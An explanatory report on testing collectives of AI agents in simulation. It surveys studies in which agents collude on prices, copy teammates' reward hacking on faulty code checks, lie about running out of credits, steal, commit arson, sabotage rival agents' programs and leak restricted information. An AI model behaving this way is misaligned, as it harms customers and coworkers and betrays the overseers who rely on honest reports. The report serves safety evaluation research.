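# How far testing AI agent collectives in simulation can establish their safety

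## What is tested when a collective of AI agents is tested?

An AI agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by taking actions. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a web search, a code editor or a payment system, and a memory that carries over from step to step. The software also runs the model in a loop, in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and plans again. Companies use single agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Several agents form a collective when they can affect one another through messages, a shared file or a shared market. A single model can power all of them, since a developer can start many copies, each with its own instructions and history.

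When AI agents interact, the collective sometimes does things that no member does alone. Researchers call this emergent behaviour. To find the harmful kinds before deployment, developers and researchers build testbeds, which are simulated environments where they can run a collective and record what happens. These tests are behavioural, meaning that the tester judges the system by what it does, without looking inside the models.

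### The parts of a configuration

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small market in which two to five AI agents run competing sellers. In each round, every agent sets a price, a formula calculates sales from those prices, and each agent sees its own sales and profit. The risk is that the agents will collude, keeping prices above the competitive level at customers' expense, which they can do without exchanging messages.

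A configuration is the complete description of one such test. It has seven parts, shown here for the largest market that Keppo and colleagues ran.

| Part | The five-seller market |
|---|---|
| Agent mix | All five agents run on one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Number | Five agents |
| Roles | Every agent is a seller |
| Connections | No messages, but each agent sees its rivals' past prices |
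| Incentives | Maximise your own profit, counting the next round's profit at 95% of this round's |
| Environment | A simulated market with a demand formula that the agents never see |
| Duration | Up to 1,000 rounds |

Researchers have varied most of the factors in these rows, and prices usually changed. Two agents settled 22% above the competitive price, three agents 36% above and four agents 11% above. Five agents never settled and ended about 3% above. When Keppo and colleagues changed the incentives by telling both agents in a pair to care only about the current round, prices fell to the competitive level. Changing the connections, by hiding the rival's price history from one of two sellers, cut the excess over the competitive price from 22% to 7%.

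Even the phrasing of a goal can affect the prices agents set. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) compared two prompts, neither of which told the agents to collude. One stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that lower prices can increase sales. According to the summary of this work in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), both led to prices above the competitive level, but the long-run prompt led to much higher ones, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. As for the environment, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports high prices even where all goods are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Standard pricing algorithms usually end up competing in such a market, but language model agents did so only under some set-ups.

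*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is the most systematic study of the agent mix. Lee ran four-seller markets with cheap models from four companies, testing eleven mixes 20 times each, and scored them on a scale from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits). Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents averaged 0.92, those with four DeepSeek agents averaged 0.24, and those with one agent from each company averaged 0.02. The gap between the most and least collusive markets is far too large to be chance, but none of the seven mixed markets differs significantly from the average of its component models after correction for multiple comparisons.

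Lee's runs also show that the same configuration can produce different outcomes. Of the 20 markets with four DeepSeek agents, ten ended near the competitive level, five near monopoly and five in between, although only the randomness in the models' output differed. A single run therefore shows only one of the outcomes a configuration can produce.

The length of a test is easy to overlook. Lee stopped at round 200, which a longer pilot had shown to be enough for Lee's own single-model markets. But prices in Keppo and colleagues' four-agent markets took 542 rounds on average to settle, so a 200-round test of those markets would have ended long before then.

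The choice of what counts as a failure is not part of the configuration, but it can also change the verdict. Keppo and colleagues measure every market against a price of 1.47 (each unit costs 1 to make), which is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee uses the same demand formula with the same settings and puts it at 1.33 for four sellers. Against that price, the four-agent price of 1.63 is about 23% too high, not 11%. The same calculation for five sellers gives a competitive price near 1.31 and an excess of about 15%, not 3%. Prices still fall as the market grows beyond three sellers, but the five-agent market is further from competitive pricing than it appears when measured against 1.47.

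### Why safe agents can make an unsafe collective

No agent in these markets does anything that a single-agent test would flag. Keppo and colleagues began with such tests, and the results were signs of competence. An agent alone in a market found the monopoly price to within 1%, and an agent given the demand formula returned near-optimal prices.

The trouble comes with the other sellers, and Lee's figures for a four-seller market show how. At the monopoly price each seller earns 0.20 per round. A seller that undercuts to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. Suppose the rivals respond by dropping to the competitive price for good, so that everyone earns 0.08 from then on. In the two-seller model that Keppo and colleagues use, undercutting stops paying once a seller's patience, the weight it puts on the next round's profit relative to this one's, passes a threshold:

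(undercutting profit − collusive profit) ÷ (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

With Lee's numbers, that is 0.14 ÷ 0.26, or a little over one half. The prompts in Keppo and colleagues' main experiments set the weight at 0.95, so an agent that pursues its owner's long-run profit, which is all its owner asked for, has good reason to leave prices high. It is not known whether the models do anything like this calculation, and Keppo and colleagues do not claim that they do.

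The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on multi-agent systems for the Australian government. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". The follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., August 2026), advises developers to "test the system, not its components". It still treats single-agent safety as the baseline, but says developers should also assemble all the agents in the configuration they mean to deploy and let them interact over many rounds.

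In the pricing example, nobody told the agents that high prices were forbidden. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used an explicit rule. Agents received programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was faulty, so that only code the instructions forbade could pass it. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. The weights and the rule were the same in both cases, so anyone who had tested the model only by itself would have called it mostly honest.

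This result could be an effect of prompts rather than of the collective, and Vaid's data partly support that reading. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents in teams, with an empty record and without that sentence, cheated in only 4 of 68. A tester could likewise paste a record of accepted cheats into a single-agent test and see much of the effect. But the tester would have to know what to paste, and in a working collective the other agents write the record. The 94% figure has a more important limit. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figure measures how readily cheating spreads once it exists and is weak evidence of how often it starts.

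Who is able to test the whole system depends on who controls the agents. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues sorts deployments into three tiers on this basis:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, so it can assemble the entire collective in a testbed.
- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. No seller can copy its rivals' agents into its own testbed. The participants have to test jointly, or each has to invent plausible stand-ins for the others.
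- In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties with no common authority over them, and the tester has to guess who will turn up.

A real version of the five-seller market would normally belong to the federated tier. Each seller would know one-fifth of the agent mix and could only estimate the rest.

Within each tier, the framework traces how risk factors (conditions such as many agents sharing one model) can lead to failure modes (such as collusion) and then to harm, and it lists controls that could interrupt this path. Testing checks whether those controls work. The framework is based on published research and conversations with companies, and it includes no new experiments. Reid and colleagues write that current testing methods rely on simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what developers evaluate and what happens in deployment.

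### Evidence from inside the models

Developers can also read all of a model's weights, record its internal activations while it works, and change the weights by further training. No employer can do this with a human employee. Some people are optimistic about AI safety largely for this reason, since developers can inspect and correct a model without waiting for it to misbehave. Safety evidence from a model's weights, activations or training is called weight-level assurance, or white-box evidence.

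In a small example, Vaid trained a probe (a simple detector that reads a model's activations) on the open model Llama-3.1-8B to recognise a statement that cheating is permitted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat scored 0.49, on a scale where an agent working alone scores 0 and an agent with explicit permission to cheat scores 1.

Critics of the optimistic view answer that some behaviour arises between agents and isn't present in any single model's weights. The probe result partly supports both views. The detector found a change inside one model, but the change appeared only when the input included the shared record, which comes from other agents in a deployed collective.

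One proposed remedy is to test the collective directly. Keppo and colleagues argue for this because existing methods cannot fully explain how a model turns inputs into outputs, and because high prices hurt customers whatever process inside the model led to them. The obvious weakness is the computing time required. A full 1,000-round run of their market took two to three days, and ten configurations used 2,235 hours of computing. There are far more possible mixes of agents, roles and environments than anyone could run.

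### Three claims a test might support

The value of such a test depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The most modest conclusion is that a failure can happen, and one recorded case is enough to establish that. Keppo and colleagues ran ten markets with two patient agents, and in all ten the price settled well above the competitive level, so tacit collusion between such agents is possible. This answers what Reid and colleagues (2025) call the question "What could happen?", which risk managers keep separate from how likely the failure is.

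Showing that a failure is rare in the tested cases requires a count and a list of those cases. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models that Vaid tested. It reported the faulty check in all 84 trials in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. This is good evidence of a low cheating rate in that configuration, but not of a zero rate, because a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would still produce 84 clean trials about one time in twenty. Keppo and colleagues based each of their results on ten runs, which can exclude much less. Ten runs would miss a failure that occurred in a quarter of all runs about one time in eighteen. Keppo and colleagues chose ten because of the expense, and say that they were looking for consistent directions of effect, not precise estimates.

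A developer or regulator usually wants to conclude that a failure is rare in deployment. That conclusion also requires the tested cases to resemble those that will occur in use, which a perfect score does not guarantee. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from its teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. In Vaid's tests, the OpenAI models copied cheats and the Claude model refused. The model versions differ between the two studies, so neither refutes the other, but a company that chose its supplier based on one study could have chosen badly for the conditions of the other. Tests of pricing agents are even harder to compare with real use. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deployments were too recent to have produced public data at scale.

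## What have simulated agent societies and markets shown?

A market with two to five sellers is one of the simplest testbeds. Researchers have also built simulated towns, where agents trade, vote and steal from one another for days, and simulated offices, where agents hand work from one role to the next. Most of these projects show that a particular failure can happen, and a few also measure what causes it.

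### How a testbed works

Emergence World, a simulated town from the New York company Emergence AI, follows the usual procedure (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). Before the simulation starts, the researchers choose a model for each agent and write the agent a role, with a job description and a long-term goal. They also set the town's starting state, in which every agent has three credits (the town's currency) and no memories or relationships.

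The agents then take turns. At each turn, the software writes the agent a new prompt, which includes where the agent is, who else is in town, what it remembers and how much energy it has left. The model picks an action from a catalogue of more than 120, such as walking to the library, sending a message or casting a vote. The software checks whether the action is possible (agents can vote only at the town hall, for instance) and, if so, carries it out and updates the town before the next agent's turn.

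The simulation logs every action, message and vote, and the researchers calculate their scores from this log. Punches are easy to count because punching is a separate action in the catalogue, but lies are harder to identify. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag the deceptive ones, and then checked the flags against recorded balances, votes and events. In one town, 12 of the 28 flags were correct, seven were wrong, and the log did not contain enough evidence to judge the other nine. A tester who relied on the classifier alone would have reported more than twice as many lies in that town as the log supports. The classifier often flagged agents who had truthfully reported a theft or a fire.

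The first well-known testbed with language model agents was Smallville (2023), in which Stanford researchers put 25 agents into a small virtual town for two days. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) recounts that the agents made friends and, after a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, asked one another out on dates. Project Sid (2024), from the start-up Altera, put more than a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft, where they took up different trades, held markets and developed the beginnings of a religion, according to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026). Each project used a single company's models, so neither could test what happens when agents running on rival companies' models live together.

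### Five towns with ten agents each

Emergence AI ran five copies of its town for 15 days. Each had ten agents in the same ten roles, including a scientist, an explorer, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist. In four towns, all ten agents ran on one model. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

An agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn mainly by pitching their recent work to the others, who vote on who gets a grant. Agents can also propose new rules at the town hall. A proposal needs 70% approval, and a successful one can change the constitution or permanently remove an agent from the town.

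The table gives the results. A crime is a punch, a theft or an arson that succeeded.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead in about four days | 183 | A few proposals before the end |
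| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, all dead within seven days | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | High turnout, with approval near 55% |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's web summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and do not fully match the paper, where the crimes of the mixed town's ten agents add up to only 237. The two accounts also differ on whether the Claude town or the mixed town voted most.

No single column is a good measure of safety. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but only because its agents did very little, even to survive. The Claude town had no crime, so a test for violence alone would have given it a perfect score, yet it had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told a neighbour that it had run out of credits and would shut down without help, when the log showed that it still had some. That count is inflated, because the same lie told to five neighbours counts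 as five.

### How models behaved in mixed company

For anyone planning tests, the most important claim in this work is that a model behaved differently when its neighbours ran on other models than when they ran on the same one. Akkil and colleagues compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in the two settings.

| Model | All agents on the same model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
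| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The Claude result has attracted the most attention. Emergence AI describes it as peaceful agents adopting intimidation and theft from their peers, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms. The evidence for this is thin, because the 0.04% consists of three acts by one agent, Kade, in a single quarrel. A Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home twice, and on the tenth day Kade threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. The threat would not count as a crime under the paper's own definition.

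Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, but an agent with Kade's violation rate from the mixed town would do the same about one time in four. The other nine agents in the all-Claude town also broke no rules, but nobody burned down their homes. The simplest explanation is that Claude retaliates when provoked in ways that never happen in an all-Claude town. This would still be a problem for testers, because a test with only Claude agents could run for a very long time without revealing it.

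The change in the Grok agents is much larger and rests on more data, with 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained them. However, Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town. Gemini agents were the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, the roles involved in much of the early fighting in the all-Grok town. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns. Emergence AI tried only one of the many ways to divide four models among ten roles, so the results can't separate the effect of the surrounding agents from the effect of role.

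Akkil told Shaastra that behaviour spreads from agent to agent. An agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within an hour, he said, and crime spreads the same way. He gave no figures, but the claim fits Vaid's finding that agents copy a teammate's cheating once they have seen the teammate get away with it.

The mixed town also shows why group-level explanations need care. Its crime count rose steeply and then levelled off, and the paper suggests that the population may have developed some internal restraint. According to Emergence AI, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died. Fewer agents commit fewer crimes, so the deaths could explain the curve without a new social norm.

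### Limits of the town experiments

Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about the models. They ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern held, but the published numbers come from one run per town. Every run had ten agents in the same roles, and the models were each company's cheaper versions. The researchers say the companies' best models might behave differently.

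Gizmodo complained that the experiment did not seem to define crime, and that the Claude town rubber-stamped whatever came up for a vote. The paper does define crime, but it supports the second criticism, since it treats any approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping.

The prompts are a more serious problem. Each agent must maintain a level of "influence", and its instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it. The same passage says that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's job description recommends physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal actions on purpose, to create moral dilemmas. All five towns had the same prompts, so the differences between models are real. But the crime counts partly measure how each model handles contradictory instructions,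 and few companies would give their agents such instructions.

The length of the run also mattered. Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and they hope that short observations could predict long-run outcomes. That may work for large-scale outcomes such as collapse, but a one-week run would have missed Kade's violations, which all came on day ten.

### Simulated markets

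Simulated markets are easier to score than simulated towns because economists have a clear idea of what a competitive market should produce. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a system in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether they were designed or arose unplanned, and by how easily their effects reach the human economy. A testbed is designed and isolated from the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect the real agent economy to arise unplanned and to affect the human economy easily, unless people take steps to shape it.

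Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a large sealed testbed in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with their agents and makes a purchase. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool worked perfectly, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A tester could find this bias by showing one agent a series of offers, but simulating the market also shows that the bias gives businesses more to gain from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

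The pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is closer to the markets that Keppo and colleagues studied. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began discussing prices almost at once and had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using only the public board where each seller listed its goods.

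Anthropic calls both results collusion. The first plainly is, since the agents wrote down their agreement. The second is less certain, because in the textbook version of this market, sellers of identical goods who compete as hard as they can also charge the same price, just above cost. Matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they stay well above 10, and Anthropic gives neither the price levels nor the number of runs. Its interpretation is still plausible, since other researchers have found high prices in similar markets where sellers exchanged no messages.

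This may be partly because copies of one model think alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. Such similarity can help or harm a group. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both do badly if both betray. When agents played this game repeatedly, they all settled on one strategy and then all betrayed their partners at the same moment, which wrecked their scores. In a test with a shared job queue, agents that could not coordinate flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the queue accepted 117.

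Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ from one another more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. A test with many copies of one model may therefore exaggerate failures caused by the agents' similarity and will miss those caused by their differences, such as Kade's quarrel with the arsonist.

### Changing one factor at a time

Some projects don't try to control what happens. AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, gives 15 agents their own computers and a group chat, and had been running for 435 days by June 2026. Its co-founder, Adam Binksmith, compared it in Shaastra to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. Observers can see that an agent became bossy or deceptive, but they cannot tell whether the model, the task or the other agents caused this.

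To find causes, a tester has to change one factor and keep the others fixed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, using 15 small scenarios. Each has a task, a set of roles and a definition of failure, all set in advance. The researchers vary one feature of the interaction, such as who can talk to whom, which agent appears to have authority or how much an action costs, while keeping the roles, prompts and objectives the same. They repeat each version several times.

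In one scenario, several agents compete for cheap computing time and can pay a fee to move up the queue. The researchers vary the fee and count how often a few agents monopolise the cheap slots. In another, a group debates a question and a moderator sums up. Repeated rounds of discussion could shift the result towards the majority view even when the moderator initially disagreed with it. Agents instructed to behave fairly or avoid collusion often still settled into exploitative strategies, as long as these were advantageous and nothing in the environment prevented them.

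One result was that groups of agents did worst when their assignments were only partly clear, because their improvisations clashed with the instructions they had. They did well when the assignments were very clear, because they followed them, and when the assignments were very vague, because they worked out a division of labour themselves. A tester who compared only the two extremes would have wrongly concluded that ambiguity does no harm.

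Anthropic ran a similar controlled test after seeing agents clash in real use. It put three copies of the same model to work on one piece of software, each told to rewrite it in a different programming language and initially unaware of the others. Each model was tested in 120 runs with the same set-up. Agents running every model sabotaged their rivals, for example with scripts that found and shut down their programs. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or with the conflict unresolved. Greater ability did not fully solve the problem, since agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

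### Five simulated offices

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to office work. It is a toolkit from Microsoft and university researchers for testing groups of agents in companies. It includes five small simulated workflows, each with a rule that the whole organisation must keep, although no single agent can see all the relevant information. The researchers ran each workflow with ten models, for a total of 1,020 main runs and 138 supplementary ones.

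| Workflow | Rule that has to hold | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Payments to one customer stay below a company-wide cap | 47 of 60 |
| Incident review | The report does not blame an outside supplier for an internal fault | 24 of 120, when a powerful vice-president blamed the supplier |
| Sales handover | The email to the customer gives the true status of a discount | 38 of 150 |
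| Delegated request | Restricted information reaches only people with permission | 70 of 90 |
| Contract routing | The contract goes to the reviewer who can see the relevant policy | 149 of 240 |

In the compensation workflow, as in the pricing markets, each agent can keep its own rules while the group breaks a larger one. Several service agents each pay a customer an amount within their own limit, but the total exceeds the cap. In the delegation workflow, the agent holding the restricted information had a channel for asking what the requester was allowed to see, but did not use it for this in any of the 90 runs.

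The incident review was a controlled comparison in which the same false claim about a supplier came from either an intern or a vice-president with power over the reviewing agent. The final report repeated the claim in 1.7% of runs with the intern and 20% with the vice-president. To separate the effect of title from that of power, Ma and colleagues ran 48 more cases with all four combinations of high or low title and power or no power. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the higher title, if anything, lowered it slightly.

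However, the follow-up was small, with 24 matched pairs of runs that differed only in whether the reporter had power. The outcome changed in eight pairs, and in seven of those the error occurred in the run where the reporter had power. Eight fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. Power is the likelier cause, but 48 runs were not quite enough to settle a question about two factors with two settings each.

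The ranking of the ten models also changed from one workflow to the next. Grok 4.3 misstated the discount to the customer in only 1 of 15 runs, fewer than any other model, but it leaked restricted information in all 9 of its delegation runs. The correlation between the rankings in any two workflows averaged 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A company that chose the safest model in one simulated office would therefore know fairly little about how safe it was in another.

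Ma and colleagues then used AI agents to try to repair the workflows. One agent read the logs and diagnosed the failure, a second changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. In the delegation workflow, for example, the repair passed the original requester's permissions along with the request. The targeted failures recurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, all in the sales handover. The models and their tasks stayed the same, so a collective can become much safer, at least against a known failure, without any change to a model's weights.

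The retest used only one model. It also showed how narrow a repair can be. When the auditing agent read the new logs, it reported 30 problems outside the original target. On review, 14 were related risks, 14 were ordinary operating failures and 2 were leads without enough evidence.

Ma and colleagues built each workflow around a particular weakness, so the failure rates in these simulated offices don't estimate how often real offices will fail. Comparing rates between conditions is more informative than the rates themselves, though each comparison holds only for the settings the researchers kept fixed. For example, power over the reviewer might matter less if the false claim were different or the reviewer had more time.

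### What developers test before release

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran on it. Few of these tests involve collectives. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found only two examples. One is a set of basic evaluations in the Claude Opus 5 system card of what groups of agents can do. The other is Vending-Bench Arena, from the company Andon Labs, in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

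In the Arena, Claude models lied to other agents, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one on business tasks and one meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. This is the best example so far of a collective test leading a developer to correct the model itself, and the correction required both the simulated market and control over the training.

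It also shows that a reasonable goal for one agent can cause trouble in a group. A customer would want an agent that other agents cannot cheat, but Anthropic's attempt to provide one helped produce an agent that cheated others. Anderson expects such conflicts to become more common as companies train agents together on larger tasks. Training may encourage collusion if it rewards cooperation, or sabotage if it rewards competition.

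Anderson mainly objects that current evaluations do not measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. His survey dates from August, and Anthropic has since published *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), a post about large teams of agents. Even so, the Arena is one market with one set of incentives, and the model rankings in EAIR changed considerably across five workflows in the same kind of organisation.

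## How many configurations can a test programme try?

The safest model in one of EAIR's simulated offices was often not the safest in another. This is a reason to test every configuration, which is possible only for very small collectives because larger ones have too many configurations.

### Counting the configurations

Suppose a tester has m models to choose from and n agents to run on them. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents on each model matters. To count the mixes, picture the agents as a row of dots, with dividers separating one model's agents from the next. Emergence World's mixed town, with two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents, looks like this:

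●● | ●● | ●●● | ●●●

A mix of ten agents running on four models can be shown as a row of ten dots, one for each agent, with three dividers separating the models. The dots and dividers fill 13 positions, and each choice of positions for the dividers gives a different mix. There are C(13, 3), or 286, such choices, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In general, n agents and m models give C(n + m − 1, m − 1) mixes.

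If every agent has its own role, it also matters which model fills which role. Each role can go to any of the m models, so n roles can be filled in m^n ways. Four models and ten roles give 4^10, or 1,048,576, assignments. The mixed town's combination of models could fill the ten roles in 25,200 ways.

The tester also has to decide which agents can communicate with each other. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is either connected or not, which gives 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible networks.

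| Agents | Mixes of four models | Role assignments | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 286 | about 1 million | about 35 trillion |
| 20 | 1,771 | about 1.1 trillion | about 10^57 |
| 100 | 176,851 | about 10^60 | about 10^1490 |

Emergence World ran five of its 1,048,576 role assignments, or about one in 210,000. Each run took 15 days, so running them all one after another would take 43,000 years. Running them in parallel would take less time but would not cost less. Testing each of the 286 mixes with one role assignment would take less than 12 years one after another, and a well-funded laboratory could finish in months by running them in parallel.

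Factors in the environment multiply these totals. Akkil and colleagues can switch the town's live news and weather on or off. Combining that switch with three levels of starting credits gives 6.3 million configurations, and letting the tester choose the network as well gives about 2 × 10^20. The wording of the agents' goals changed prices in the pricing markets, but there is no natural way to count the possible wordings.

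Small testbeds with interchangeable agents largely avoid the problem. Lee's four-seller markets allow only 35 mixes of four models, and Lee tested 11 of them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing*, a short guide to the technique, concludes that comprehensive testing is infeasible beyond small numbers of agents.

Even within one configuration, agents can take many paths. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, points out that the number of possible tool-call sequences grows combinatorially, which rules out exhaustive tests of long runs. If one agent has 120 possible actions and takes ten in a row, there are up to 6 × 10^20 possible sequences. Each run shows the tester only one sequence, which the tester doesn't choose.

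### Why one configuration needs many runs

Runs of the same configuration can end differently by chance alone, as Lee's DeepSeek markets showed. Later agents react to small random differences in earlier agents' actions and can magnify them.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured herding among AI agents by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. The AI version used 48 newly generated songs, presented only as titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. The agents took turns picking four titles, reading the lyrics and deciding which of the four to recommend.

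For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the others' choices, which showed how much each song appealed to that model. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In eight of them, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and in the other eight, the songs were also listed in order of popularity. Every world started with zero recommendations. Worlds in the same condition shared the same model, songs and procedure, so they could differ only through chance and the agents' reactions to it. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

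Random halves of the population gave almost identical results when agents chose independently, but parallel worlds diverged for every model when agents could see the counts. The first 30 agents largely determined the outcome. In the worlds ordered by popularity, the correlation between a song's share of recommendations among the first 30 agents and its share among the other 690 ranged from 0.79 to 0.998 across models. The correlation was highest for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, for which the songs' own appeal hardly mattered (0.12).

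Some of this correlation would exist without herding, because early and late agents have similar tastes. For GPT-5, the early agents' choices (0.89) were only a slightly better predictor than the songs' own appeal (0.82). But early choices were the better predictor for all 13 models when the songs were ordered by popularity, and for 12 of the 13 when they were not.

Longer runs might not fix this. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds where people could see the counts, later choices moved back toward the songs' own appeal. The AI worlds showed no consistent correction, although Hashemi and colleagues caution that the two experiments differed in several ways. More capable models were less prone to diverge, so today's best models may herd less on such a simple task. Each AI world used a single model, and the agents did not talk to each other or have any incentive to agree, so the results may not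 carry over to mixed teams.

A world of 720 agents gives a tester a single observation of a collective outcome. A tester who ran only one world would see a clear winner and could easily mistake it for the model's real preference.

Most projects have the resources for only a few repetitions. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on single runs and reports 30 runs of one simulated technology forum. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market, used ten runs per condition for most experiments and five for its tests of scale.

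Five runs per condition can be too few to establish even a large effect. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three ways of governing a group of agents, with five runs of each. On four measures, every governed run scored better than every unconstrained run. There are 252 ways to split ten results into two groups of five, so chance alone would produce a perfect separation in one direction or the other 2 times in 252, or 0.8% of the time. The researchers made 15 comparisons, and the standard correction multiplies 0.8% by 15, giving 12%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a perfect separation could not have passed this test with five runs per condition.

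Testers can save some runs by pairing them, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes. Both versions of a simulation get the same random seed, the number that determines its random events. Pairing helps less if the seed does not control the language models. In the trading simulations of *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), the seed initially fixed the starting conditions and the order of actions but not the models' output, so matched runs could still diverge. A second study also fixed the models' seeds.

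### What a clean record proves

Suppose a collective fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any failure rate above this bound would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

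| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A claim that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs therefore requires about 30,000 clean runs. A test plan that allows for one failure requires about 47,000 runs. At two to three days per run, 30,000 runs of Keppo and colleagues' market would take at least 160 years of computing time. Weaker claims require far fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies, uses the same formula to show that about 45 clean episodes are enough to establish a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

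The formula does not include the number of possible configurations. A tester who draws configurations at random, in proportion to how often each will occur in use, needs 30,000 clean runs whether there are 286 possible configurations or 10^20.

But the bound then applies only to the average failure rate across role assignments. If exactly one of Emergence World's assignments always failed, 30,000 random draws would miss it 97% of the time, and a company that deployed it would see every run fail despite the low average. Showing separately that each assignment fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take 31 billion runs.

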